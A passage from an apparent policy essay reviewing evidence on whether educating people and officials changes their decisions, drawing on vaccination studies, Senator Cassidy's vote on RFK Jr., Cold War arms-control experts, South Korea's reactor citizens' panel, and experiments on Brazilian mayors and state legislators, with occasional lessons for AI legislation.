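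The evidence on social processes was promising but limited. The best of it comes from natural experiments. Some student residences at Harvard hosted flu vaccination clinics and others did not, so chance determined how many of a student's friends had a clinic nearby. Neel Rao, Markus Möbius and Tanya Rosenblat (2007) used this to estimate that a student became up to 8.3 percentage points more likely to get the vaccine when an additional 10% of her friends did.

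Researchers have tested direct methods far more often. Julie Jacobson Vann and colleagues (2018) pooled 55 trials of reminders, such as letters and phone calls. In a 2010 trial by Gretchen Chapman, one of Brewer's co-authors, university employees received either a flu vaccination appointment, which they could cancel, or an invitation to book one. Brewer's 2017 trial covered 30 clinics in North Carolina. His team trained some clinicians to announce that a child was due for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, and others to hold open conversations with parents. BJC HealthCare, a hospital group based in St Louis, went further and made flu vaccination a condition of employment in 2008.

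| Method | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Usual care | About 8 percentage points more people vaccinated |
| Appointment already booked | Invitation to book | 45% vaccinated, against 33% |
| Clinician announces that the vaccine is due | No training | About 5 percentage points more children started the HPV vaccine |
| Clinician invites a conversation | No training | No clear gain |
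| Vaccination required for the job | The same employer a year earlier | 98% vaccinated, up from 71% |

The last row is a comparison over time without random assignment, but a jump of 27 points to nearly everyone is hard to attribute to anything but the requirement. None of these methods teaches people much. Reminders and booked appointments work on people who already want the vaccine or at least don't mind it, and there are usually many of them. The requirement works even on people who dislike the vaccine, without changing their opinion of vaccines.

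Persuasion can still be useful when it reaches the people who make the rules, as an education programme for decision-makers aims to do. Somebody at BJC HealthCare had to decide on the rule, and that decision changed the behaviour of thousands of employees. But decision-makers also forget, put things off and go along with whatever is already on the agenda, so a course that convinces them may not lead them to act. For them, the equivalent of a booked appointment might be a draft amendment ready to file before the deadline, or a law that expires unless the legislature renews it.

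### When telling people the facts did work

The strongest evidence against this pessimism comes from the Czech Republic. In *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. They then asked about 2,100 members of the public to guess that figure. Nine in ten guessed too low, and the most common guess was 50%. News reports may have caused the error by giving sceptical doctors as much space as the rest.

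In March 2021, before most Czechs could get a vaccine, the team told a randomly chosen half of the participants what the doctors had actually said. They then asked all participants about their vaccinations over the next nine months. Those who saw the doctors' figure were about four percentage points more likely to get vaccinated, and the gap lasted to the end of the study. That is a large effect for a few sentences that cost almost nothing to send, though it is only about half of what reminders achieve.

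The lesson corrected a belief about a group that people already trusted, without explaining how the vaccine works. That belief probably mattered to the decision, since many people do what they think their doctor would advise. The timing probably helped too, because people heard the figure while they were still deciding, and a vaccination cannot be undone. A nine-month effect would be harder to achieve on a vote that a legislator can reverse the next year.

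Other studies of the same idea give mixed results. In an American experiment, *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, a similar message improved attitudes and reduced belief that vaccines cause autism, but the sample was small and unrepresentative, and better attitudes do not necessarily lead to vaccination. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports research from December 2021. By then, people in rich countries had long had access to free vaccines, and those still unvaccinated had mostly made their choice. People who saw more agreement among scientists supported vaccination more, but the researchers found no evidence that seeing this agreement caused their support. The climate messages described in the last section also changed beliefs about experts far more than they changed anything else.

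Such a message seems to work when people badly misjudge a group they trust and have not yet made up their own minds. Both conditions can hold for an AI bill. A legislator may think that nobody in her party's business wing wants safety rules, or that engineers in her state regard them as a nuisance. An honest survey could confirm her belief, but if it showed she was wrong, she might act on it sooner than on a lecture about how models fail.

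### Doctors as patients

Briefings and leaflets may fail because they are too short to teach people enough. Doctors are a good test of this, since they have years of training and good reason to look after themselves. If people fail to follow medical advice because they lack knowledge, doctors should follow it much more closely than everyone else.

*Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2019) compared doctors who were patients in the US military's health system with similar patients who were not doctors. The data covered ten years, according to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ. The study looked at care with proven benefits and at care with little benefit, which a well-informed patient should avoid. Doctors did only slightly better on both, and not on every measure. The study was meant to estimate the most that information campaigns could achieve, and the estimate was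 low.

*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used Swedish records to check whether people followed 63 guidelines on medication. People with no doctor in the family followed them 54.4% of the time. Doctors and their close relatives followed them about half the time, 3.8 percentage points less often than otherwise similar people.

These numbers have several possible explanations. Frakes and his co-authors suggest that even well-informed patients mostly do what their own doctor recommends, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. If so, patients have the knowledge but seldom use it, because their doctor in effect makes the decision. Another possibility is that doctors know which guidelines they can safely ignore and their relatives benefit from that judgement, since the Swedish gap was wider for guidelines with a weaker medical rationale.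 In that case, expertise does change conduct, and some of the patients who disobeyed were right, as the Cumbrian farmers were. Doctors may also be careless about their own health, or differ from other patients in ways that the records don't show.

The second reading has some support. Persson and Maria Polyakova, who both worked on the Swedish guideline study, found in separate research with Yiqun Chen that people with a health professional in the family tend to live longer, and that younger relatives are more likely to have the HPV vaccine. American data on childbirth point the same way. Doctors who give birth are about 10% less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers, and their treatment depends little on whether the hospital profits from surgery, while other mothers' treatment does depend on it. Expertise seems to help most when the adviser has a financial interest. A legislator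 who hears mainly from lobbyists is in a similar position, so technical understanding may help her more by protecting her from bad advice than by persuading her to do what experts want.

Experts don't always act on what they know. In 11 European countries, fewer than 30% of health-care workers had the seasonal flu vaccine, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Behavioral Science Can Help World Leaders Reach Vaccination Goals*.

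### A doctor's vote on a health secretary

When the Senate considered Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s nomination as health secretary in early 2025, Bill Cassidy knew far more about vaccines than most legislators know about the subjects they vote on. Cassidy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, had practised medicine for 30 years, specialising in liver disease, and had helped to set up a free vaccination programme for schoolchildren. Kennedy, President Donald Trump's nominee, had spent years questioning the safety of vaccines and linking them to autism, though he told senators that he was "pro-safety" and not against vaccines. Cassidy chaired the Senate's health committee and also sat on the finance committee, which had to vote on the nomination before the full Senate did.

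Cassidy's knowledge and beliefs were never in doubt. In remarks his committee published as *Chair Cassidy Delivers Closing Remarks During HELP Hearing on HHS Secretary Nomination*, he told Kennedy that he used the weight of the evidence to reassure parents, whereas Kennedy used selected evidence to cast doubt. He also said that he had been struggling with the nomination.

Cassidy voted for Kennedy in the finance committee on 4 February 2025. All 14 Republicans on the committee backed Kennedy and all 13 Democrats opposed him, Healthcare Dive reported, so one Republican defection could have stopped the nomination there. Cassidy explained his vote that day in a speech his office published as *Cassidy Delivers Floor Speech in Support of RFK, Jr* (2025). He repeated that vaccines are safe and do not cause autism. He said he agreed with Kennedy about ultra-processed food and chronic disease, and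 hoped that Kennedy could help health agencies win back public trust. On vaccines he relied on promises that Kennedy would keep the CDC's committee of outside vaccine advisers without changes, work within the existing safety systems, leave up the CDC's statements that vaccines do not cause autism, and speak with Cassidy several times a month.

He was also under pressure. Flaherty, McDuffie and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Bill Cassidy, a lifelong vaccination advocate, wound up voting for RFK* that paediatricians urged him to block Kennedy while Kennedy's supporters jammed the phone lines. Cassidy had voted to convict Trump at his 2021 impeachment trial and already faced a challenger in the 2026 Republican primary. One person familiar with his thinking said that he was 95% of the way to voting yes the night before the vote, and that vaccines were the remaining obstacle.

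The full Senate confirmed Kennedy by 52 votes to 48. All four Republican senators who were doctors voted for him. The only Republican to vote against him was Mitch McConnell, a lawyer who had survived polio as a child.

In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine advisory committee, saying that a clean sweep would restore public trust. In November the CDC rewrote its web page to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence. It kept the old heading and noted that it did so because of an agreement with Cassidy. Cassidy objected to several of Kennedy's changes at the time.

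His vote did not save his seat. Trump endorsed Representative Julia Letlow, and Cassidy came third in the May 2026 primary with nearly 25% (Beaumont and Brook, 2026, *US Rep. Julia Letlow, endorsed by Trump, wins the GOP primary*). In August, after courts had blocked the administration from changing the childhood vaccine schedule, Trump signed an order calling for children to get fewer vaccines (Stein, 2026, *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids*). Cassidy called it a "stupid thing to do" in an interview with ABC News (2026, *GOP Sen. Bill Cassidy on Trump’s vaccine executive order*).

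CBS News reported in *Cassidy says Trump needs to be "radically honest" on vaccines* that by September the country had recorded its most measles cases in more than three decades. Vaccination rates had been falling before the confirmation, so it is hard to say how many of those cases to attribute to Kennedy. In November Cassidy listed measles deaths among Kennedy's failures and said that if he were president he would choose someone else, according to CBS News' *Sen. Bill Cassidy slams RFK Jr. for "series of failures"*. Yet in August he had told an interviewer that he did not regret his vote and would have needed to be clairvoyant to foresee what Kennedy would do, according to Raw Story's *'Sit down and shut up'* (2026), a critical account from a left-leaning outlet.

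Critics say Cassidy, a doctor, knew better and gave in to his party. That may be right, but the evidence also fits his own account. He knew the medicine, but he had to judge whether Kennedy would keep his word, which medical training does not teach. He may also have reckoned that a promise from Kennedy was worth more than a fight over the next nominee. If he had cared only about pleasing Trump, he could have voted yes without asking for anything. Most likely both the promises and the pressure influenced him, since the promises let him cast the vote his party wanted without giving up his view of vaccines.

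More teaching about vaccines would not have changed this, but advice on how to enforce the promises might have. Cassidy gave up his strongest bargaining position when he voted to confirm Kennedy. Afterwards he could hold hearings and object, but he could not remove him. A legislator who trades her vote on an AI bill for a company's voluntary commitments has the same problem, however well she understands the models.

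## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power: trusted experts and slow persuasion

Czechs could act on what doctors thought about a vaccine because they already trusted doctors. Leaders who make nuclear policy depend on experts even more, because no two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war and nobody knows from experience how one would go. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share methods and policy ideas and have access to government. In the best-known nuclear example, an idea about missile defence that American academics were discussing around 1960 became part of a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union.

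### Why a shield can bring more missiles

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming warheads. Although it is defensive, it can lead the other side to build more missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that East and West have 100 missiles each, and each believes that 50 must be able to get through to deter the other from attacking. East builds a shield that stops 60% of incoming missiles. Only 40 of West's missiles would now get through, so West builds 25 more to bring the number back to 50. East has paid for a shield and is as exposed as before, and if the shield fails during an attack, 125 missiles will land instead of 100.

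Shields can also make a crisis more dangerous. If West could destroy 80 of East's missiles in a surprise attack, a shield that could not stop 100 missiles might stop the remaining 20. West might then be tempted to strike first, and East, knowing this, might be tempted to fire before it lost its missiles. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out this logic in a 1961 book. As Cameron (2025) explains in *Negotiating Primacy*, they wanted treaties to favour weapons that could survive an attack and to restrict both shields and very accurate missiles.

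In late 1966, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to start building, US defense secretary Robert McNamara made the case to President Lyndon Johnson using his staff's estimates of how many Americans would die in 1976 if the Soviet Union struck first. The figures below come from *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*.

| American defence | Deaths if Moscow did not react | Deaths if Moscow added missiles |
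|---|---|---|
| None beyond existing plans | 100 million | 100 million |
| Light, with extra protection for 25 cities | 15 million | 90 million |
| Heavy, with extra protection for 50 cities | 10 million | 75 million |

McNamara thought it virtually certain that Moscow would react, so he told Johnson to ignore the middle column. A sceptic could answer that 25 million lives are worth saving even at $20 billion. The cost comparison also depended on a guess about how many Americans Moscow thought it needed to be able to kill. If the number was 22 million, Moscow could cancel each dollar of American defence with 25 cents of new missiles. If it was 66 million, that would take about $1.67.

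### McNamara and Kosygin at Glassboro

In June 1967 Johnson met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch on the first day Johnson asked McNamara to explain the problem. The National Security Archive (2021), a research library of declassified documents, describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, but Kosygin answered as if McNamara had proposed limiting only defences. Kosygin said offensive weapons were the root of the problem, and that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called them cheaper than defensive ones. Two days later he said arms talks could only be academic while the Vietnam War went on.

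Kosygin, who had trained as an engineer, seems to have understood the argument. He had heard it four months earlier in London from the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and his foreign secretary. According to notes that an American official copied from the British record, preserved in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin told his hosts that he "fully understood" that defences stimulate the other side to build more offensive weapons, but he rejected the conclusion. If every country perfected its defences, he said, nuclear war would be neutralised, and he accused the Americans of looking for ways of "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He also said that he did not want to build ABM systems, because they cost too much.

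Kosygin had completed the learning step and accepted at least part of the claim about cause and effect. But he disagreed about the goal, preferring to abolish nuclear weapons or defend against them rather than leave cities exposed on principle. He also distrusted the Americans, suspecting that they wanted to preserve a lead.

The setting didn't help. In August, Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, received a letter from Moscow, where its writer had been talking to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington. According to the letter (National Security Archive, 1967), Dobrynin said that Johnson should have had McNamara speak to Kosygin alone. He thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing when he and Dobrynin talked privately. The lunch had also broken up before McNamara finished. Dobrynin added that it was hard for a diplomat to argue about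 this subject, because opponents of an agreement could raise technical points that he couldn't dispute. The letter's writer thought these opponents were the Soviet military.

McNamara also failed to persuade his own president not to build an antiballistic missile (ABM) system. Johnson had heard every side of the argument, and in January 1967 he discussed it with a group that included the former science advisers of Eisenhower and Kennedy, according to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967). In mid-1967, under pressure from the Joint Chiefs and hawks in Congress, he still approved a light ABM system.

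### Scientists who could answer the generals

Soviet officials could take technical advice more easily from their own scientists than from American visitors. Scientists from both blocs had met since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences and in smaller groups that grew out of them. In conversations in 1964, American scientists told Soviet colleagues that ABM systems would not stop a determined attacker and would set off an arms race, and they proposed a treaty. Two of the Soviet listeners had standing in Moscow that no American could match, and Physics Today's *Arms control physics* credits them with helping to persuade their government. They were Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

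Persuading the Soviets took years. In March 1967, American officials told NATO that Soviet officials and scholars had heard the argument against missile defences at Pugwash and understood it "well enough to publish rebuttals" (*NAC ABM Briefing*, 1967). Jeremy Stone, later head of the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty. By the end of 1969 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, was telling the Americans that ABM systems were destabilising. In May 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two local sites, later cut to one.

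Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American epistemic community created the shared understanding behind the treaty. With no nuclear war to learn from, leaders based their expectations on abstract models that only specialists could build. In his account, the American government adopted the experts' ideas as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. The experts did not have to lobby from outside for long. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists the members of a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control around 1960. Besides Schelling and Halperin, they included Walt Rostow and McGeorge Bundy, who were both advising Johnson by the time of Glassboro, and Henry Kissinger, who handled the negotiations for Richard Nixon.

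Evangelista adds that respect for scientists in the Soviet Union gave a few of them privileged access to the leadership, whereas American scientists had to compete for access with many other groups. It was therefore hard to get an idea into the closed Soviet system, but the system acted quickly once the right person had been convinced. As evidence of influence, he quotes an internal Soviet assessment from September 1972 that lists the ABM Treaty among the results of Pugwash proposals. The assessment comes from Millionshchikov's own papers, and Millionshchikov had strong reason to tell the Academy that his travels had been worthwhile.

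### Cost, parity and Congress

Even the publisher of *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista's book on these networks, acknowledges that many observers think the activists had a negligible effect. Other explanations also fit the dates. Soviet planners knew that missile defence was very expensive, and McNamara estimated that a full Soviet system would cost $20 to $25 billion. The Soviets were also learning from their own attempt to defend Moscow. In 1970 the CIA noted that they had scaled it back, probably because an attacker could overwhelm it.

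Nuclear parity, a rough equality in weapons, may matter even more. In 1966 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have between 800 and 1,100 intercontinental missiles by mid-1971, against about 1,000 of the main American type. A deal in 1967 would have frozen a Soviet disadvantage, which the 1972 deal did not do. If parity was what mattered, Kosygin's objections at Glassboro were partly a way to delay a deal until the Soviet Union caught up.

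American domestic politics pushed in the same direction. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) uses White House records to show that Nixon and Kissinger did not want this treaty at first. Kissinger, who had taken part in the seminars, told Nixon in May 1969 that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation deadlier and a president who feared retaliation might lose his nerve in a crisis. He understood the experts' model but disliked what it implied for American power.

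Congress then forced Nixon's decision on missile defense. In August 1969 the Senate tied on funding his anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, and only the vice president's vote saved it. The White House kept the system partly as a bargaining chip. In April 1970 the American negotiators offered to let each side defend only its capital. Nixon and Kissinger may well have expected Moscow to refuse, but the Soviet delegation liked the offer. Nixon's defense secretary worried that the news would leak and that Congress would refuse to pay for anything larger. By June 1972 Kissinger was making McNamara's argument to members of Congress, that limits on defenses reduce the incentive to build offensive missiles.

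The strongest argument that the experts mattered is that the rival explanations depend on them. Congress balked partly because scientists had said that the system would not work. Cost and parity explain why Moscow was willing to stop, but a government that is merely short of money does not need a theory that defence is dangerous, and the Soviet premier had found that theory repellent in 1967. On the other hand, a government that expects to lose a race has good reason to adopt any theory that justifies banning it. The experts probably supplied the terms of the bargain, while parity and the Senate determined when the two governments would accept it. Not everyone had to be persuaded of the same thing, because the treaty served people who wanted disarmament, people who wanted stability and people who wanted an American advantage (Maurer, 2018, *The Purposes of Arms Control*).

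The idea also needed continued support. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2002.

### Ronald Reagan in the autumn of 1983

Reagan is the usual example of a leader changed by vivid information. He took office in 1981 committed to a military build-up against the Soviet Union, but in January 1984 he gave a notably conciliatory speech about the Soviets. Three of his experiences in between could count as lessons.

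On 10 October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". In early November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on alert. In his diary for 18 November, Reagan described a Situation Room briefing on the American plan for nuclear war as "a most sobering experience". He also wrote that the Soviets were so paranoid about attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended one. About 100 million Americans watched the film when it was broadcast on 20 November.

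The diary is good evidence that the film and the briefing moved him, but weaker evidence that they changed his policy. He wrote after the film that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent, which a supporter of the build-up could have written without seeing it. He had already said in a radio address in April 1982, a year and a half before these events, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought."

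The war scare is the hardest of the three to judge. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. But some historians, working from Soviet-bloc records, doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack. American officials also learned most of what they knew about the scare in 1984, after the conciliatory speech, though Reagan was clearly thinking about Soviet fears in November 1983.

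Other things could have influenced Reagan in the same months. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, a large movement was demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons, the build-up had given him more confidence to negotiate, and he faced an election. With one president and so many causes at once, nobody can say what he would have done without the film or the briefing. Cameron doubts that there was a real shift from confrontation to engagement, as many historians describe. He finds that in the talks on long-range missiles, the administration kept pursuing an American advantage to the end while describing it in the experts' language of stability.

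### Nuclear winter

At the end of October 1983, a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan announced that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and chill the continents for weeks or months. They published the calculations in *Science* that December. A Soviet team ran its own climate model and got a similar answer. These results implied that a country might ruin its own harvests by launching a nuclear attack, even if nobody fired back.

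Von Hippel (2013) recalls in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that the physicist Sergei Kapitsa, known in the Soviet Union for his weekly science programme, appeared on American television from Moscow to discuss the calculations. Kapitsa compared the results to 1816, the year without a summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the East Indies. Reagan used the same comparison in a newspaper interview early in 1985.

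Neither government drew the conclusion Sagan wanted, at least at first. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter was possible but uncertain, and that the prospect strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. Soviet officials used the findings abroad as an argument against American weapons. By 1986 other American modellers had found milder and more variable cooling, which some called a nuclear autumn. Officials who had never liked the theory could then point to the dispute.

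Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, said that the nuclear winter models had been a great stimulus to him. His account deserves some weight because he did seek deep cuts in nuclear weapons. But he was recalling his motives years afterward, and the Soviet economy gave him other reasons to cut weapons.

### Star Wars: when the president has his own expert

On 23 March 1983 Reagan had called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" with a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, popularly known as Star Wars. Kosygin had expressed a similar hope in London, and a generation of American physicists had spent their careers arguing against it. A few months after Reagan's speech, a group of puzzled Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel chaired, to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their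 minds. Stone replied that the federation had not.

Reagan had plenty of expert advice. He listened to Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb and believed lasers powered by nuclear explosions could shoot down missiles. An official can find a distinguished scientist to support almost any policy, and he will listen to the one he trusts. Critics such as the physicist Richard Garwin pointed out that an enemy could destroy large laser stations in orbit, and that sensors would struggle to tell warheads from light decoys in space. Reagan kept his missile defence programme and refused to accept any limits on it.

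The criticism had more effect on Congress and the Soviet leadership than on the president. Congress grew sceptical, restricted the programme to research and development, and rejected the administration's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty more permissively. In Moscow, Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, advised Gorbachev and had already led a critical review of Soviet plans for laser defences. His colleagues argued in 1984 that cheap countermeasures would work better than a copy of the American system. Gorbachev called missile defence "sheer fantasy" in 1985, and over the next two years he phased out most of the Soviet programmes he had inherited.

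Velikhov's access also mattered in the debate over banning nuclear tests. In July 1986 von Hippel showed Gorbachev a seismogram in which a Norwegian station had picked up a 500-ton chemical explosion in Kazakhstan, 4,000 kilometres away, during an earthquake elsewhere. This was evidence against the American claim that nobody could verify a ban. Velikhov had meanwhile invited American seismologists to set up instruments at the Soviet test site. When members of the Politburo objected and Gorbachev wondered whether to let the project go ahead, Velikhov told him that the Americans "are already here".

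For some time, Gorbachev still refused to cut missiles without limits on Star Wars. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, back from internal exile in December 1986, argued in public that the American system would never amount to much and that Gorbachev should take the cuts. According to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, the Soviet leadership endorsed that view two weeks later. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, had urged the same change in a memo in February 1987. That December, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated 2,611 missiles.

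Von Hippel took part in much of this and naturally remembers the scientists' role best. The comparison between the two leaders is still useful, because both heard the same physics. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, and a friend could tell him that the shield would not work. Reagan had already announced his vision of the shield on television, and his friend told him that it would work. Unlike Velikhov, an expert who works for an AI company also faces legislators who may discount a warning from a firm with something to sell.

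### South Korea's citizens and two reactors

Experts can also teach ordinary people whose decision a government has agreed to follow. Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in May 2017 after promising to scrap two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and move the country away from nuclear power. Builders had finished more than a quarter of the work. In June his government paused construction, handed the question to a citizens' panel, and said it would follow the panel's decision.

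A neutral committee under Kim Ji-hyung, a retired Supreme Court judge, ran the deliberation. It surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone, then drew 500 from those willing to take part, matching the panel to the country by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. Of these, 471 stayed to the end. For about a month they studied a booklet and online lectures in which supporters and opponents each made their case, and they could put questions to both sides. In mid-October they spent three days together, hearing experts from both sides and discussing the arguments in moderated small groups. The committee asked for their views during the process.

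| Opinion on the two reactors | Resume construction | Stop for good | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First telephone survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the three-day meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |

When the committee then asked everyone to choose, 59.5% wanted construction to resume. Both camps grew as undecided people made up their minds, the pro-construction camp by about 21 percentage points and the other by 12. The change was largest among people in their twenties and thirties. Fewer than a fifth of them had favoured the reactors at the start, and more than half did at the end. Even so, 53% of the panel wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the longer term, and only about 10% wanted it to rely more.

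Moon accepted the verdict within days, and construction resumed. His cabinet also followed the panel's other preference, which Moon shared, by confirming a plan to build no more reactors and to retire old ones as their licences expired. His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, reversed that plan in 2022.

The committee had no randomly assigned comparison group, so news and campaigning could account for some of the shift, although ordinary national polls stayed fairly close over those months. Opponents of the reactors complained that the other side could draw on state-funded nuclear institutes for its experts. The money already spent on the site was also a strong argument for finishing the reactors, and a panel choosing a new project would not face that argument.

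Still, opinion moved much further than in the experiments on single messages about climate or vaccines. The panel had a month, heard the best case from both sides, and knew that its answer would count. Because the government had promised to follow that answer, the panel's preference led directly to official action. This may have suited Moon, who could now drop an expensive campaign promise without seeming to break it. A legislature could copy the format for a divisive question about AI, such as whether a company should need approval before it releases a model. It would have to say in advance what it would do with the answer, and let people who disagree about the risk write the booklet together.

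## Experiments on politicians and officials

The South Korean panel had a month to study, and the government had promised to follow its recommendation. Most officials get far less time and have to defend their decisions to colleagues, voters and a party. Several research teams have run randomised experiments on people in office to see whether a short lesson changes what they believe or do, and the most encouraging results come from Brazil.

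### What Brazilian officials would give up to see a study

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The researchers worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association that represents most of the country's local governments and holds large conferences for mayors.

In one experiment, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, used a tablet during conference breaks. Each official guessed how much a programme for very young children would raise the children's cognitive skills in the official's own municipality. Each then received 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could bid some of them to see the result of a real study. The computer drew a price in tickets at random, and officials whose bids covered it paid that price and saw the result, so they had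 no reason to bid less than the result was worth to them. The average bid was worth about $36, under the researchers' assumptions about the value of the trip. The researchers set the price at zero most of the time, so 80–90% of officials saw a result whatever they had bid, and the team could study more than just the most interested officials.

Officials moved roughly a third of the way from their own guess to the study's finding. A hypothetical mayor who expected a gain of 10 points and read about a gain of 40 would now expect about 20. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimate. On average, officials gave no extra weight to results that confirmed what they already thought. In a 2019 draft of the paper, Hjort and colleagues also reported telling some officials, truthfully, that left-wing governments had backed such programmes. This made no detectable difference to how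 officials of any party responded.

Officials who came to think better of the programmes also bid more for advice on how to run one, which suggests that they had become more interested in acting too. But they were bidding their own lottery tickets, which were worth far less than a preschool programme costs a municipality. The team measured the officials' beliefs only minutes after the lesson and did not follow up on whether anyone started a programme.

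### Forty-five minutes on tax letters

The other experiment did measure a governance choice. In late 2016 the association held a convention in Brasília for mayors about to begin their terms. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors who planned to attend and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes had worked in several trials. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder raised payment by 10%, and a reminder that also said most people pay on time raised it by 20%. Mayors saw a sample letter, asked questions and took home a short brief.

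Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the uninvited group, 32% reported sending some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

The ten-point increase is the effect of attending, and only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. Inviting 100 mayors therefore led about four more municipalities to send reminders, which is still a good result for a 45-minute talk. But the margin of error on the ten points is about as large as the estimate, so the true effect of attendance could be close to zero or as high as 20 points.

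Several findings make it more likely that the effect was real. Tax officials reported nearly the same increase as mayors, although they had not attended the session and had less reason to flatter its organisers. The session taught that the typical gain in tax payment was 12%. Estimates by officials in the comparison group were off by about seven percentage points, and attendance cut that error by a fifth. The error fell among tax officials as well as mayors, so someone had evidently passed the lesson on. Attendance had no effect on the use of online purchasing systems, which the session did not cover.

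The researchers cannot tell whether the evidence itself mattered. A presenter who recommended the letters without mentioning trials might have had the same effect. The session may also have reminded mayors to send letters they already meant to send.

Reminder letters were an easy case, as the researchers acknowledge. They cost little and bring in money, which Brazilian mayors badly needed during a fiscal crisis. No party campaigns against them, and a mayor can order them without waiting for a council vote or another level of government. A mayor who accepts the evidence therefore has few reasons not to act, so a change in belief leads almost directly to a change in preference and action, unlike for the mother with two reasons to refuse a vaccine.

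### Briefing legislators one at a time

Legislators can rarely put a policy into effect alone, but they can add their names to a colleague's bill. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, spent two years inside an unnamed American state legislature and reported three experiments in his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018). He worked as an intern for the legislature's Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' issues. Party leaders and the bills' sponsors approved the experiments.

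Zelizer's first experiment covered 16 bills on veterans' affairs and 76 legislators. He briefed each legislator in person on four of the bills, chosen at random, and used the other 12 for comparison. A one-page report explained the problem, the cost and the change in the law. One bill would have stopped military training courses from using up students' scholarship hours, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he left out the views of other politicians and interest groups.

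Legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the bills they were not. Almost all of them attended the briefings, so the effect of being invited was nearly the same as the effect of attending, unlike in Brazil. Zelizer went to the legislators' offices, whereas the Brazilian mayors had to miss part of a convention to attend.

The briefings criticized one of the 16 bills, which had a drafting error serious enough that powerful lobbyists opposed it. About 93% of unbriefed legislators later voted for the bill, but the rate was 17 points lower among those who had been briefed. Zelizer finds it reassuring that learning about a flaw made legislators more cautious. However, the sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote, so some of them may have been acting on out-of-date information. Zelizer singled out this one bill afterwards, and chance could explain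 much of the gap. But the risk of out-of-date information is greater with AI, because a briefing on what models can do may be wrong within months.

Zelizer also found that briefings roughly doubled co-sponsorship, from 5.1% to 10.7%, among legislators with an average record of supporting the bill's sponsor, but hardly affected those who seldom supported the sponsor's other bills. The briefings helped legislators act on sympathies they already had. This widened the gap between those who started out friendly and those who did not, without anyone having to reject the facts.

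Conditions were unusually favourable. The legislature had abolished its veterans committee some years earlier, and none of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, so the caucus faced little competition as a source of information. Few people oppose helping veterans, and of the six bills that reached the House floor, only the one with the drafting error drew any No votes. Legislators also risk less by adding their names to a bill than by voting against their party.

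### When an officemate has been briefed

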